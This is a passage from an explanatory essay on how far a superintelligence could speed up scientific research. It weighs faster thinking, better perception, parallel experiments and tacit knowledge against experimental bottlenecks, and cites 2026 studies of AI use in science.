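But experiments may also get harder as a field advances. A graphene researcher who commented on *Superintelligence 5* described this happening in his field. Graphene is a form of carbon one atom thick. In the first experiments, which won a Nobel Prize, researchers placed a sheet of it on a surface and attached a few wires. Within several years, a publishable experiment could require two sheets with another material between them, wires in precise positions, and perfectly smooth surfaces throughout. If each project's experiments took a tenth longer than those of the project before, the eighth project would save only about 7% of the original waiting time.

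### Learning more from fewer observations

Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to need far fewer observations than people do, mainly because it would be better at perception in the broad sense. In *That Alien Message*, people read a few of the aliens' physics papers and learn far more from the experiments than the aliens had. A superintelligence could presumably do the same with our journals. Bostrom's quality superintelligence is similar. It can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster than they are, and he compares the difference to the one between people and other animals.

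*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* lists several ways better thinking could replace waiting. A mind might realise that earlier observations already contain the answer, or find a quicker test that is just as reliable. It might combine many tests in one complicated experiment and untangle the results afterwards. Sometimes it could skip the test by building a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right.

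People already do some of this when experiments are expensive. Programmers can try out a change in minutes, so they often release imperfect software and fix it later. Engineers can't do that with a space probe, so they plan it very carefully, fit in as many experiments as they can, and add general-purpose instruments that scientists can use to test ideas they have after launch.

The same page uses Einstein to argue that good thinkers often don't need a new test. It says general relativity waited eight years for one, until astronomers measured how the sun bent starlight during the 1919 eclipse. Careful thinkers could already tell the theory was right, because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't.

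The actual history only partly supports the perception account. Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, three and a half years before the 1919 eclipse. The eight years are counted from 1911, when he used an unfinished theory to predict half the correct bending of starlight. He later corrected the figure by reasoning, before anyone had measured it, which supports the perception account. But if physicists had trusted his reasoning in 1911 and skipped the test, they would have believed the wrong figure. Einstein also used observations of Mercury's orbit, which had puzzled astronomers since 1859. He didn't have to wait for this evidence because other people had spent decades collecting it.

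If better perception cuts the 20 experiments to five and the mind also thinks 1,000 times as fast, the project is about eight times as fast. Faster thinking alone makes it twice as fast, and fewer experiments alone make it 1.6 times as fast. The combined gain is larger because a fast mind spends almost all its time waiting for experiments, so cutting three quarters of them nearly quadruples the project's speed.

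Much therefore depends on whether any mind could manage with five tests. There is a minimum, because each test can provide only limited information, and a real mind won't reach it. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* argues that a mind could infer much less from some data than actually follows from it. The reduction in tests will also vary between fields. A mind that understood chemistry better might reject 15 of 20 candidate drugs without testing them, but doctors would still have to give the other five to patients and watch for side effects that take years to appear.

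### Running experiments at the same time

All these results are for a project that runs one experiment at a time. If it can run several at once, the number of rounds replaces n in the formula. With four at a time, 20 experiments take five rounds, 12 take three and five take two. The table shows each version's speed as a multiple of the original project's, for a mind that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person.

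| Experiments needed | One at a time | Four at a time | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (speed only) | 2.0 | 8.0 | 39 |
| 12 (speed and more knowledge) | 3.3 | 13 | 39 |
| 5 (speed and better perception) | 8.0 | 20 | 39 |

Running four experiments at a time helps the mind that is only fast exactly as much as better perception did. If the project can run all its experiments at once, knowledge and perception save no time, though they still save money because the project needs fewer laboratories.

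The right-hand column is rarely achievable, because scientists often need the result of one experiment to design the next. If the 20 experiments include a chain of five, each depending on the one before, the project needs at least five rounds however many laboratories it has. A mind with better perception could guess the early results correctly and start further along the chain.

People can also run experiments at the same time, so part of the speedup in the table comes from having more laboratories. A human team that ran four experiments at a time would be 1.6 times as fast as the original project. With the same laboratories, the fast mind is about five times as fast as that team, compared with eight times as fast as the original project.

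A capable mind might also shorten the experiments themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares's website gives the example of the Human Genome Project, which was scheduled to take 15 years and finished in 13. Scientists mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using improved methods and equipment. Better tools can speed up research dramatically, but these researchers worked for more than a decade before the speedup came.

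### Skills that nobody has written down

Some knowledge gaps are hard to classify because other people know the answer but haven't recorded it. One example is tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to state it fully. It includes manual skills and much learned recognition, such as a chick sexer's ability to tell male chicks from female ones. A superintelligence that had read every document at Zeiss still couldn't make one of the company's mirrors.

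Smith gives rare-earth refining as another example. These metals are hard to separate, and Chinese refiners have spent four decades learning small tricks that make the process cheap. American and Japanese companies understand the chemistry but can't match the cost. Smith again proposes using sensors and recordings of people at work, from which an AI system could suggest small changes to the process. He expects many of these changes to fail, so even on his account the system learns partly by experiment.

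*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* is more pessimistic about systems that stay inside an AI company. It argues that nobody can get good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need for that practice. Learning more efficiently from each example wouldn't help, because in most cases the data don't exist. Smith's sensors might solve this by creating the missing data, but a company would first have to put AI systems into real factories.

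The system would then get data only as fast as the factory made mirrors. Suppose a plant makes 40 mirrors a year, and the system needs to observe 400 to learn what the best workers do differently. That will take ten years, however fast the system thinks. If better perception cut the number needed to 100, it would take two and a half years. Watching several factories at once would also help if they worked in similar ways. Sensors may also miss something important, such as the slight resistance a worker feels while polishing, in which case more recordings of the same kind wouldn't close the gap.

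### Is testing already the bottleneck?

If the model is roughly right, AI that mainly speeds up thinking should leave scientists with more ideas than they can test. Evidence from 2026 suggests this is starting to happen. For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, which they mostly spent on more research. Nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Mihai Codreanu.

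A longer backlog doesn't prove that testing is holding science back. If AI makes it easy to produce mediocre hypotheses, scientists will accumulate many that aren't worth testing, and leaving those untested does no harm. The survey also relies on scientists' own impressions. A more informative study would measure whether the time between proposing a good hypothesis and getting a result has changed.

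Other reports suggest that AI helps less with experiments than with desk work. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, draws that conclusion from the same study. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages, which is partly to be expected because a chatbot can't carry out experiments. In their survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but they had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they were probably more enthusiastic than most.

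Drug research is a more concrete example of the imbalance. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* (Blekhman, 2026) describes two AI systems, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, that did within hours the reading, hypothesis-building and data analysis that would typically take a research team weeks or months. Robin identified a possible treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. But if a drug takes ten years to develop and AI saves three months of thinking, patients will get it only 2.5% sooner. The benefit would be much larger if the system also picked drugs that were less likely to fail.

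*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) explains why mathematics has moved faster than biomedicine. Checking a candidate solution in mathematics costs almost nothing, so a system can generate huge numbers of them and keep the best. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and its result only partly answers the question. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

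Automated laboratories may reduce some of the delay from experiments. Sisson's *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (2026) reports that robots already run experiments around the clock, in fields from battery chemistry to cancer therapies. A laboratory that used to operate eight hours a day could run up to three times as many short experiments this way. It would gain much less if each experiment required a month for cells to grow, unless it had room to grow more cells at once.

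### Three forecasts for three kinds of gap

The table below compares what the accounts imply for each kind of gap. The three numbers in the last column come from the illustrative project with one experiment at a time, for a mind that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person. Tacit knowledge belongs mostly in the last column because, even though someone already has the skill, an outsider has to observe skilled people or practise to learn it.

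| Source of the advantage | Already recorded by others | Derivable from existing evidence | Discoverable only by new observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Closes almost at once, because the mind can read a whole field in hours | Closes up to 1,000 times as fast, if people would have found the answer eventually | About 2 times as fast, since waiting takes up nearly all the time |
| Stored knowledge | Often no gap to close, because the mind already knows the answer | Closes gradually, as each result supplies methods for the next | About 3.3 times as fast, because known results replace some experiments |
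| Perception, broad sense | Closes quickly, and the mind also notices what the writers missed | Closes soonest where people have the evidence but overlook the pattern | About 8 times as fast, because each experiment teaches the mind more |
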